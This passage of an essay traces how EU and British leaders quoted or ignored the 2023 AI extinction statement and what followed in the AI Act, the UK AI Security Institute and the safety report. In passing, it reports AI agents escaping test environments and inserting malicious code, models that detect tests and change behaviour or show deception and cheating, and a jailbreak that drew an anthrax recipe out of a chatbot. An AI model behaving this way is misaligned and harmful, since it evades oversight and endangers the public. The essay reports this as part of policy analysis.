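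She could therefore cite the makers of AI to introduce the same proposals with or without quoting the 22 words. In one respect the New Delhi version suited her purpose better, because a call for regulation is a more direct reason to pass a law than a sentence about priorities. The statement contained no such call, but several heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman, had separately made one.

The sentence gave her a much more serious danger to point to, but it is unknown whether she chose it for that reason. Neither speech indicates who put it into the Strasbourg draft, and von der Leyen did not explain there why she picked this warning over others. The different audiences may have mattered, since many G20 governments were more interested in getting access to AI than in restraining it, but that is speculation.

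In New Delhi she also said that the EU had presented "the first ever law" on AI in 2020. The Commission actually published a white paper that year, a discussion document that came before the bill.

### Reception

The Parliament's press release on the debate, reproduced in Europalov's *Årstale av Europakommisjonens president i Europaparlamentet 13.9.2023 med pressemelding* (2023), mentioned AI in its headline, last in a list that began with Ukraine. In *Mixed response from MEPs after State of the EU speech*, Zsiros (2023) found that von der Leyen's own party praised the speech and that other groups were sceptical about her priorities. The arguments that made the news were mostly about subjects other than AI. European Business Review's live coverage reported disputes over migration and the treatment of judges in Poland and Hungary.

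Journalists who did write about AI focused more on the proposals than on the warning. The Italian news agency ANSA led with the global panel and mentioned "the risk of extinction from AI" further down, without the comparison to pandemics and nuclear war. Mangin, writing for a Brussels bulletin on EU affairs, led with the supercomputers and left out the extinction warning.

In DIGITALEUROPE's *Our reaction to Ursula von der Leyen's State of the European Union* (2023), Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads the technology trade association, welcomed most of the speech but regretted its "pessimistic portrayal of AI". She called AI "the solution to the climate crisis" and a main driver of competitiveness.

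Other critics thought von der Leyen had helped the industry. In *La Presidente von der Leyen e il "rischio di estinzione da IA"*, a post to an Italian mailing list, Daniela Tafani reproduced the whole AI passage and called it "un caso da manuale di cattura del regolatore", a textbook case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee. Tafani added no argument.

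Kayser-Bril (2026) wrote *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the harms of automated decisions. When tobacco companies faced regulation, they said the evidence was too weak and asked for more research. According to Kayser-Bril, AI companies found a better method, which is to talk about a danger so large and distant that discrimination, disinformation and deepfakes look minor, and to present themselves as the only people able to control it. As evidence that this worked on politicians, Kayser-Bril says that the Commission's 2021 documents did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, and that von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in 2023, praised the American companies' voluntary rules moments later, and pushed to water down the AI Act within months.

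Parts of this are wrong. Kayser-Bril credits the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who were two signatories among hundreds. The Commission's proposal to loosen the AI Act came in November 2025, more than two years after the speech. The theory also fits poorly with von der Leyen's 2023 request that Parliament pass, as fast as it could, a binding law written largely about present harms. If AI companies hoped that talk of extinction would distract her from the Act, it had not done so by September 2023. DIGITALEUROPE's complaint also shows that the technology industry as a whole did not welcome such talk, although a European trade association and an American AI laboratory can easily want different things.

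The voluntary rules are better evidence for the critics. Von der Leyen had just described a danger comparable in kind to nuclear war, and nobody proposes to manage nuclear weapons through their manufacturers' voluntary promises. However, she intended the AI rules as a stopgap, at least in Europe, until the AI Act applied.

### What became of the AI Act

Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The final text added a category to the Commission's 2021 proposal, general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

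Loss of control appears in recital 110. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose, and they impose no duties. This one lists risks that "international approaches" had identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", help with biological and nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias, and disinformation. It does not list extinction, and the largest disaster it describes is a chain reaction of harm that could affect "up to an entire city".

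So the Act did end up covering some of the ways the signatories thought AI might kill people on a large scale. It is doubtful that the statement or von der Leyen's speech contributed much. The Parliament already wanted binding duties for foundation models, and ChatGPT had made it awkward to pass a law that barely mentioned them. The speech may have helped supporters of binding duties prevail over France, Germany and Italy, which argued for self-regulation in November 2023. Those supporters didn't need to believe that AI could cause extinction, because the risk of hacking or of faulty software spreading through the economy could also justify the duties.

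Developers had to comply with the duties on general-purpose models from August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2026. A code of practice published in July 2025, which companies may follow to show compliance, goes further than the recital. It requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks, one of which is loss of control.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the Act. It would postpone the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending by up to 16 months, because the Commission said the technical standards were not ready. It left the duties on models with systemic risk in place. The shortage of standards and pressure from businesses explain the delay well enough without the extinction statement, though Kayser-Bril's argument looks stronger here than it does for 2023, because the rules the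 Commission wanted to delay address present and documented harms.

### From supercomputers to gigafactories

The supercomputer initiative grew quickly. In January 2024 the Commission proposed AI Factories, publicly funded centres that give start-ups and researchers computing power, data and technical help. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 sites for them. In early 2025 von der Leyen also announced AI Gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

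Machines of that size could train a model past the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about three days. This assumes that each of 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100 during training, for a total of 4 × 10¹⁹. The EU would then be paying to train a model that its own law presumes to carry systemic risk. It could do so consistently, just as a government can build roads and enforce speed limits. But the defence available in 2023, that European start-ups were too small to matter for extinction risk, would not cover the gigafactories.

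### Her speeches of 2025 and 2026

Von der Leyen gave no State of the Union address in 2024, an election year. The theme of her next address was Europe's independence. In *State of the Union 2025*, von der Leyen (2025) promoted the gigafactories and said that "a European AI is essential for our future independence", but the passage on AI contains no warning. At the G20 in South Africa that November, she again presented a plan for AI with three pillars (*Statement by President von der Leyen at the G20 Summit, Session III*). The first pillar was now investment in gigafactories, whereas in 2023 it had been guardrails.

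She still relied on the makers of AI for her view of where it was heading. In May 2025 she told a budget conference that AI would reach human-level reasoning the following year. Seventy-three scientists asked her to withdraw the claim, saying that it rested on technology executives' marketing and that such hype could lead to harmful policies (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). Their complaint applies only partly to the statement she quoted in 2023, because many of its signatories were academics who had no AI products to sell.

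Von der Leyen began speaking about risk again in 2026. At the G7 summit in June she called for independent bodies to evaluate new models before they reach the market, according to ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. But she continued to stress economic competition. In late August she told French employers that AI was "an economic and technological battle" and that European businesses needed to scale up, in remarks quoted in The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026).

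Three weeks later, on 16 September 2026, she used the State of the Union address to call for slowing down. Soares and Jahangir (2026) reported in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech* that she warned of hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and of models that improve themselves, and cited recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and inserted malicious code. This was much more specific than anything she had said in 2023, when she could cite only a list of worried experts.

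Even so, her main argument was again that the developers were worried. She said that the chief executives of the most advanced companies wanted to slow down work on self-improving models, and added, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." The developers were less united than this suggests. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) traced her phrase "pace the frontier" to an essay that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published four days earlier. Altman and Elon Musk had supported Amodei, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had publicly opposed a slowdown the day before she spoke. Meta's leaders had also not signed the 2023 extinction statement.

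The European Commission's summary of the speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), lists as its first item on AI von der Leyen's proposal to bring the main laboratories together and discuss how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". Stanciuc noted that von der Leyen gave no date and named no companies, and that the Commission already had enforcement powers over the same models. Von der Leyen also promised to work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluating models and on early warning. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) included this pledge alongside the slowdown in its summary.

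A slowdown in frontier AI development would hurt Europe less than the United States, since most of the leading laboratories are American. Von der Leyen seemed comfortable with that position. She said in the same speech that Europeans did not need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir called this a major shift from 2025.

Several people they interviewed were unimpressed. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "being copied almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying in Brussels, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails while the Commission was working with the industry to deregulate. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, welcomed her directness about the risks. But Uuk said Brussels still lacked clear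 red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a plan for dealing with a system that nobody could show to be under human control.

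## The British government, May to October 2023: Rishi Sunak and Oliver Dowden

Rishi Sunak's government was discussing existential threats from AI before the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. On 24 May, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. All three would later sign the extinction statement. Their joint statement with Sunak, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), mentions risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".

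The government had also committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce to help public services use large AI models and to research their safety. The technology investor Ian Hogarth soon became its chair. Ministers had modelled it on the taskforce that bought Britain's Covid vaccines, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Sunak therefore had money, a team and an interest in the subject before the statement was published. A New York Times report, reprinted as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), traces Britain's later AI institute to the Downing Street meeting. In the report, Sunak recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to" the three executives.

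Sunak shared the extinction statement on Twitter when it came out, commenting that the government was "looking very carefully at this". The Center for AI Safety later cited this comment as evidence that it had influenced top leaders, but the dates suggest that Sunak was already interested in the issue. He also told broadcasters that people would be concerned by reports of "an existential risk like pandemics or nuclear wars" and that he wanted them to be reassured, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. The government's plan at that point, set out in a March white paper, was to leave AI to the existing regulators in each sector rather than create a new one.

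### June 2023: Washington and London

On 7 June, during a visit to Washington, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first major summit on AI safety. The UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited the extinction statement as background, saying that "dozens of leading experts" had warned the previous week that AI could endanger humanity "in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons". "Dozens" understated the number of signatories, which was in the hundreds. The announcement also introduced the phrase "in similar ways". The signatories had compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war as priorities, but a computer system that escapes human control would not endanger people in the way a warhead does.

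Sunak told Sky News the same day that he was "not going to get into the business of scaremongering". He then said that the creators of AI had talked about risks "on a scale on parallel with nuclear war and pandemics", and that people would rightly be worried to hear this. He said he had been bringing the companies together to discuss guardrails, and added that "regulation is important". According to LBC's report of the interview, *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023), he "appeared to acknowledge" the scale of the risks.

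Others in his government took a different tone that week. Matt Clifford, who was advising Sunak on the Taskforce, said that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans". Paul Scully, the technology minister, told a conference that the focus should not just be on a "Terminator-style scenario". Lucy Powell, of the Labour opposition, suggested licensing AI developers.

At London Tech Week on 12 June, somebody asked Sunak, who was sitting beside Hassabis, directly whether he believed there was an existential risk. Hughes (2023) reported in *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* that Sunak talked first about jobs and misuse by "bad actors", then about "capability overhang", by which he meant that AI might be able to do things its creators had not envisaged. He said this led to risks that "some would call existential", while others would put them alongside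 pandemics or nuclear war. The signatories had made both points in one sentence, but Sunak attributed them to two different groups and did not say which he agreed with. When António Guterres was asked a very similar question in New York that day, he moved the conversation to human agency. Both leaders were more willing to report the experts' view than to give their own.

### Dowden at the General Assembly, 22 September 2023

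Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, spoke for Britain in the General Assembly debate that Guterres had opened three days earlier. In *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly*, Dowden (2023) briefly discussed climate change, migration and the war in Ukraine, which he called "the issues of the moment", and spent the rest of his time on AI.

Dowden began with the benefits, saying that AI could ease or even solve every challenge on that year's agenda. He then listed dangers that were already visible, such as teenagers hacking bank accounts and criminals duping voters with deepfakes. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, he expected the main risks to come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". Somebody might use a system to do harm, it might cause an accident, or it might pursue goals its makers did not intend.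 In June, Hendrycks and his co-authors had sorted the dangers in much the same way. Dowden also mentioned their remaining category, a race between companies or armies, when he said that "the starting gun has been fired".

This was much more specific than anything Guterres or von der Leyen had said when they cited the experts. Dowden also said that Britain wanted the summit to discuss threats to biosecurity, cyber attacks, and "the danger of losing control of the machines themselves".

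Immediately after this list, he addressed anyone who thought such warnings were sensationalist or belonged "in the realm of science-fiction". He said he would simply point them to the words of hundreds of AI developers, experts and academics, and then read out all 22 words of the extinction statement.

This is close to how the Center for AI Safety meant its list of names to be used. It is a fair reply to somebody who thinks only novelists and cranks believe in the danger. It is much less persuasive to somebody who knows that many experts are worried but thinks they are mistaken. That person would want to hear how AI could kill everybody, and Dowden had listed causes of risk without explaining how any of them could lead to extinction.

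The quotation also supports some items on his list better than others. His audience did not need hundreds of experts to convince them that cyber attacks were real, because attacks were happening every day. People who dismiss AI risks as science fiction mostly mean loss of control, but the signatories had not said that extinction would come about in that way.

Dowden said that he was no expert on AI, but that governments would "ignore this expert consensus at the peril of all of our citizens". A month later, Sunak qualified the claim of consensus by mentioning experts who disagreed.

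Dowden said that governments had in the past regulated new technologies only after the event, but that AI regulation had to develop "in a parallel process with the technological progress" and was already falling behind. He wanted governments to meet more often than once a year and the Taskforce to become "a permanent institutional structure". He said companies should not "mark their own homework", a phrase Sunak also used. UN News' *World must pass ‘AI stress test’, UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit* led with the summit.

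### Sunak at the Royal Society, 26 October 2023

Six days before the summit, Sunak gave a speech on AI at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He said that a speech about the opportunities would have been easier, and was the one he really wanted to give. That morning he had visited an eye hospital where researchers were building a model to predict heart attacks and strokes from a picture of the eye. But he thought he owed people honesty about the dangers, and the government had just published its own analysis of them.

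Sunak first described how AI could be misused. He said it could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, that terrorists could use it to spread fear and destruction, and that criminals could use it for cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. He then turned to "the most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity could completely lose control of AI, through the kind sometimes called superintelligence.

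Sunak introduced the extinction statement with the word "Indeed" and quoted it in full, linking it to the danger he had just described, loss of control. This gave the warning a narrower meaning than the signatories' phrase "from AI", which also covers deliberate misuse. Von der Leyen had not named a cause when she quoted the same words in September.

Sunak then said that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", that he did not want to be alarmist, and that "some experts think it will never happen at all". Of the three leaders who quoted the statement word for word, only Sunak told his audience that experts disagreed about the risk.

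Quoting a call for a global priority is compatible with telling people not to worry, because a priority for governments need not be a worry for everybody else. Most people don't lose sleep over the world's thousands of nuclear warheads, but they still want somebody to work on arms control. Some signatories would still have objected to the reassurance. David Krueger, for example, thinks extinction is more likely than not unless governments change course, so he could hardly agree that it belongs among the "most unlikely" cases.

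Reporters took different messages from the speech. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) opened by attributing to Sunak himself the view that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, much as some newspapers had attributed the experts' comparison with nuclear war to Guterres. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* began with Sunak saying that the risks were serious "but nothing to lose sleep over".

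### From a small chance to no new law

Sunak said that the risk was uncertain and unlikely, but he gave two reasons to act on it anyway. He said that "the consequences would be incredibly serious" if it did materialise, and that many of the biggest AI developers were themselves warning about it.

The first reason is an expected-value argument. Sunak gave no figures, but hypothetical ones show how it could justify public spending. If the chance of extinction were one in a thousand, the expected death toll would be eight million. Spending £100 million to cut that chance by a hundredth would prevent 80,000 expected deaths at £1,250 each, which is very cheap by the standards of any health service.

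Such arguments can be made about any disaster with enough victims, even an invented one, so they also need some reason to think that the chance is more than negligible. Sunak gave the developers' warnings as that reason, so the quotation mattered to his argument even though the signatories had put no number on the risk.

Sunak then argued that governments had to test AI models for safety, which only the companies were doing. He said the companies did not always understand what their models could become capable of, and competition gave them a motive to hurry. He added that only governments could properly assess the risks to national security. But Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Sunak called this a point of principle, because Britain believed in innovation and would always presume in favour of encouraging it. He also asked how anybody could "write laws that make sense for something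 we don’t yet fully understand".

His question about understanding had some merit. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act barely addressed the most capable models, and legislators would have written a better first draft if they had waited two years.

But a government can require companies to report accidents, or to let its inspectors test a model before release, without fully understanding how the model works. Sunak wanted that kind of testing and chose to get it by agreement rather than by law. Limited understanding is also a weaker reason to wait when the harm is irreversible, because proof of an extinction risk could come too late. How fast Britain should have legislated in 2023 still depends on how soon dangerous systems were likely to arrive, and all Sunak said about timing was "right now".

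Sunak's position had also changed since June, when he said that regulation was important. It is hard to reconcile with Dowden's September speech, in which he said governments had to avoid the mistake of falling behind the technology. By saying "not to rush", Sunak left himself room to legislate later, so he didn't strictly contradict either remark, but the emphasis had changed a lot in the five weeks since Dowden's speech.

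### The measures

Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute, which he called the world's first, to examine and test new kinds of AI. He said he would push for the first international statement on the nature of the risks at the AI Safety Summit the following week. He would also propose a global panel of experts, nominated by the countries and organisations attending, to publish a report on the state of AI science. Like von der Leyen in September, he said the IPCC had inspired the idea.

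These measures fit his argument fairly well, since each was a way to learn more about a risk he had described as uncertain. The last third of the speech was about growth. He mentioned almost £1 billion for a supercomputer, £2.5 billion for quantum computers, and another £100 million to speed up the use of AI in treating diseases. He tied this spending to safety by saying that "the future of AI is safe AI" and that a country that led in safe AI would attract jobs.

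*Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) gives some support for that. It says that an industry of more than 12,500 people who check that AI systems work as they should has grown up around the institute. Some of those people would probably have found similar work without the institute.

### Objections, and the government's reply

Several academics responded within hours in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), a collection of reactions from the University of Oxford. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the claim that nobody understood AI well enough to regulate it "overly bleak", because researchers had spent years explaining how AI works and mapping its social and ethical risks. He also argued that good law begins with values. Laws against discrimination, for example, set standards for how people must be treated whatever technology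 a company uses, and the European Union had rules for automated data processing in 1995. In his view, Sunak was letting the technology and the private sector determine what could be regulated.

This is a strong objection to Sunak's general statement about law, but it is weaker on loss of control, the risk he had quoted the signatories on. Legislators can require humans to stay in charge of AI, but someone still has to work out how to test whether a particular system would obey.

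Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, objected to the people Sunak was listening to. She said that serious researchers, many of them women, had been raising the alarm for years, and that politicians took an interest only when "powerful men with ties to big tech" did so. She thought technology executives' conflicts of interest were too deep for them to advise on their own regulation. Sunak had partly agreed, saying that the companies should not mark their own homework. But he had also cited the developers' warnings as a reason to believe in the risk, and he was relying on their cooperation to measure it.

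Matthias Holweg of Oxford's business school thought fears of existential risk were misplaced. He believed AI was several stages of development away from becoming so powerful or getting out of control, and saw no credible path to its becoming sentient. He saw a clear danger in AI systems deciding who gets access to services such as finance and education. His point about sentience doesn't answer the fears of existential risk, because a system could pursue a harmful goal without being conscious. It was reasonable in 2023 to think that dangerous AI was several stages away, but the British government's own testers were much less relaxed three years later. Holweg also predicted that companies would follow the European AI Act, making Britain's decisions largely irrelevant to them.

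Critics from industry, academia and the unions complained that distant dangers were drawing attention away from present ones. At an event the day before the speech, Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which makes image generators, said that the focus on frontier AI reduced the debate to "a small basket of speculative risks", Computer Weekly reported. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge said that nobody at Bletchley Park would be asking whether AI would create new monopolies. Andrew Pakes of the trade union Prospect noted that the summit excluded workers and their unions.

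Sunak had already answered this in the speech, where he said the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. At the end of the summit, he described the delegates' discussions in much the same way. About fifteen months later, in February 2025, after Labour had come to power, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told Parliament that other parts of his department dealt with bias. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, also said that the team had always concentrated on serious risks with security implications, which, if true, means the critics had understood the institute's focus in 2023 more accurately than Sunak had described it.

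### Bletchley Park, 1 and 2 November 2023

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) reported four results from the summit at Bletchley Park. Every country present, including the United States and China, had signed a declaration on the nature of the risks. All of them had also agreed to nominate experts for the scientific report, which Yoshua Bengio would chair. A group of "like-minded governments" and AI companies had agreed to work together on testing new models before release. South Korea and France would host further summits.

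China's signature was an achievement, and Sunak reminded the audience that some people had told him not to invite the Chinese. The agreement on testing was more limited. It set out principles, but the companies accepted no legal duty to hand over their models.

Sunak did not use the extinction statement in this speech. He quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had said that AI was likely to be "the best or worst thing to happen to humanity", and promised to make it the best. He had less need of the experts' warning by then, because he was thanking governments that had already come rather than explaining to the British public why a government should spend time on the subject, as he had a week earlier in October.

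### The institute up to late 2026

Kyle renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It gained a team on criminal misuse and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to use AI in public services. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised the turn towards defence, partly because frontier models have security weaknesses.

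The Star reported that by May 2026 the institute had about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding. Its annual budget was about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

The Star's reporter watched four of the institute's experts try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. It refused at first, but after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. It reports such failures to the companies, which try to fix them. It also studies whether models detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, which would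 make tests for loss of control much harder to trust.

Most of this work concerns the misuse that Sunak listed first in October 2023. The institute's weakness, which he accepted when he decided not to legislate, is that it has no regulatory power and the companies do not tell it how they train their models. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model only the week before. The Cabinet Office did not deny the report in that reply. Parliament also had trouble getting access to the institute. On 7 September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director, Henry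 de Zoete, to press for a meeting it had first requested in July.

Still, voluntary access has had some success. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Mythos was too good at finding security flaws to release publicly. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test the model.

### The International AI Safety Report

The expert report that Sunak proposed became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio. The first edition came out in early 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) say in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member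 of its advisory panel, and that the experts had full discretion over the content. The IPCC's member governments, by contrast, approve the summary of each of its reports line by line. Without such approval, the AI report's conclusions bind governments less, but the experts had no need to soften them.

The 220-page 2026 edition supplies much of what the signatories left out in 2023, covering what AI systems can do, which risks are emerging and how well people can manage them. Like the extinction statement, it recommends no particular policy (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, 2026). Bengio told the newsletter Transformer that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and that researchers were now seeing early signs of deception and cheating in frontier models (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

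In February 2025, Kyle cited Bengio's report when he told Parliament that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Sunak had cited the extinction statement to make nearly the same point in October 2023.

### Sunak's successors

Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in July 2026, gave a much more urgent warning than Sunak's. On 30 November 2026 he read the Liaison Committee, a committee of senior members of parliament, two passages from a letter the AI Security Institute had sent him. The institute wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", although the institute remained "highly uncertain". *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript of the exchange. The institute also warned that current safety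 methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham read from this letter where Sunak and Dowden would have quoted the extinction statement. The institute's language is milder, mentioning "harm" rather than extinction, but the letter describes how things could go wrong. It also comes from the government's own scientists. Sunak had no such body to quote in 2023, and Burnham credited him with creating it.

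Burnham kept some of Sunak's approach. He said that he did not want to alarm anybody, and he too cited the developers' views, saying that even people in the laboratories were becoming worried. He proposed four principles for an international agreement in 2027, when Britain leads the G20: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that does good. In the UK government's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, so access to their models still depended largely on their consent.

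In October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and wanted a middle way between that and "boomerism", according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). On 2 December, *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* (Lynch, 2026) reported that Narayan had suggested he was worried about the possibility of extinction. The two positions are compatible, but the change of emphasis was noticeable.

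Sunak seems to have made little use of the statement after the Royal Society speech. In his interview for the 2026 New York Times report, he defended the institute with his other argument from that day, that companies "can’t be left to mark their own homework".

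## Leaders who knew of the warning and did not repeat it

Von der Leyen, Dowden and Sunak quoted the extinction statement word for word between 13 September and 26 October 2023. The known quotations come from only two institutions, the European Commission and the British government. No other head of government or of an international organisation appears to have quoted the statement since, but this is hard to confirm because nobody keeps a full record of what leaders say. A prime minister who read it to a national parliament in Portuguese or Korean might well have gone unnoticed abroad. Even the Center for AI Safety, which had good reason to collect such quotations, used only von der Leyen's as evidence in its review of 2023.

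### The General Assembly debate of September 2023

The debate that Guterres opened on 19 September 2023 is a fair test of how far the warning had spread, because nearly all of the UN's 193 member states send a speaker and choose their own subjects. An unofficial compilation of the passages on AI includes 25 speakers: Guterres, an archbishop speaking for the Holy See, and representatives of 23 member states. Twelve were heads of state or government. Only Dowden quoted the extinction statement, and no one else used the word "extinction" in a passage about AI.

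On a generous reading, six of the 25 said that AI might endanger humanity as a whole or escape its control.

| Speaker | What he said | Whose view he cited |
|---|---|---|
| António Guterres, United Nations | generative AI may lead to more danger than people can control | some developers, who wanted regulation |
| Joe Biden, United States | people must govern AI and not let it govern them | nobody's |
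| Prince Albert II, Monaco | AI is one of the existential threats the world faces | nobody's |
| Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel | machines could eventually control humans | nobody's |
| Oliver Dowden, United Kingdom | reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | hundreds of developers, experts and academics |
| Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore | AI in weapons raises the risk of nuclear escalation | Guterres's |

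The other 19 mostly talked about more immediate problems. Gabriel Boric, the President of Chile, described a mother who had gone to the police a few hours earlier because boys at school had used AI to make pornographic images of her daughter. Giorgia Meloni, the Italian Prime Minister, argued that machines had taken over physical work and freed people for intellectual work, but that AI now threatened to replace the intellect too, leaving more and more people unnecessary. Mia Mottley of Barbados worried about fake news and democracy.

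Guterres's plans for new institutions drew more support in the debate than the experts' warning did. The leaders of Slovenia, South Korea and Monaco, as well as Balakrishnan, welcomed his advisory body on AI or offered to work with it, and Spain offered to host the headquarters of a future AI agency. A government can want such bodies for the sake of jobs, human rights or its own influence, so this support is weak evidence of what anyone thought about extinction.

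The compilation is incomplete. Digital Watch's *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)*, a summary by an online observatory of digital policy, lists a remark on AI by Cameroon that the compilation lacks. Several entries also seem to have been typed from the interpreters' audio and contain apparent mishearings, such as "ferment" human dignity in Boric's speech. Entries for speeches given in English are more reliable. In the passage where Dowden compares governments to Edison before the light bulb, for example, the compilation differs from the official United Nations text by one word, "similarly". Errors this small could spoil a short quotation, but they could hardly hide a second reading of the 22-word statement.

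If a leader did not mention AI in the debate, that is also weak evidence of indifference. Presidents have about fifteen minutes to speak, and one whose country faces a war or a flood may take AI seriously and still leave it out.

### Netanyahu and Abela

Netanyahu spoke on 22 September, the same day as Dowden, and went further than any other head of government in the debate. He spent the last six minutes of his speech on AI, according to the Jewish news agency JTA, and repeated arguments he had made to Elon Musk a few days earlier.

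Netanyahu listed the dangers in rising order, from damage to democracy, lost jobs, crime and hacking to AI-driven wars on an "unimaginable scale". He said there was perhaps a worse danger, previously found only in science fiction, that "self-taught machines could eventually control humans". This wording comes from Digital Watch's *Imagine world of AI*, and JTA's quotation is nearly identical. Netanyahu thought humanity might have only a few years to adapt, and called on the leading nations to address the dangers together even as they competed. He then spent longer on the benefits, from clean energy to the end of traffic jams, and joked that he sounded like a John Lennon song.

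Netanyahu and Dowden both expected their audience to associate the danger with science fiction. Dowden answered with a list of experts. Netanyahu said in his own voice, with a "perhaps", that the idea had stopped being fiction. Speaking in his own voice commits a leader more firmly than quoting scientists does, because he can't later say he was only reporting their views. It also gives a doubtful listener less reason to agree, since a prime minister has no special knowledge of whether machines will take control. Netanyahu warned about control, not extinction, so his warning concerned existential risk in the broad sense.

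Robert Abela, the Prime Minister of Malta, used the same debate to argue against fear. MaltaToday's *Malta calls on Russia to withdraw from Ukraine* reported that he criticised sensationalist headlines about "machines taking over". The unofficial compilation quotes him as blaming "deluded media headlines", but "deluded" may be a mistranscription of "lurid", which sounds similar and better fits MaltaToday's paraphrase. He said that AI would have a huge impact, that the right decisions could make it a positive one, and that leaders should not fear it "as a coming catastrophe". As evidence, he mentioned six Maltese pilot projects in areas from healthcare to traffic management.

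Six successful pilot projects would show that AI can be useful, but they have no bearing on whether much more capable systems could become dangerous. All the signatories of the extinction statement could accept that AI is useful, and several of them ran companies that sold it. Abela also treated the fear as a media invention and did not mention that several hundred experts had signed a warning less than four months before. Dowden's remark that day about people who call such warnings "sensationalist" fits Abela's speech, though Dowden had presumably written it beforehand.

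Abela took international action more seriously than the danger. He opened *Speech by Prime Minister of Malta Robert Abela* (Abela, 2023) with John Donne's line that no man is an island, and when he turned to AI he said that failing to work together was no longer an option.

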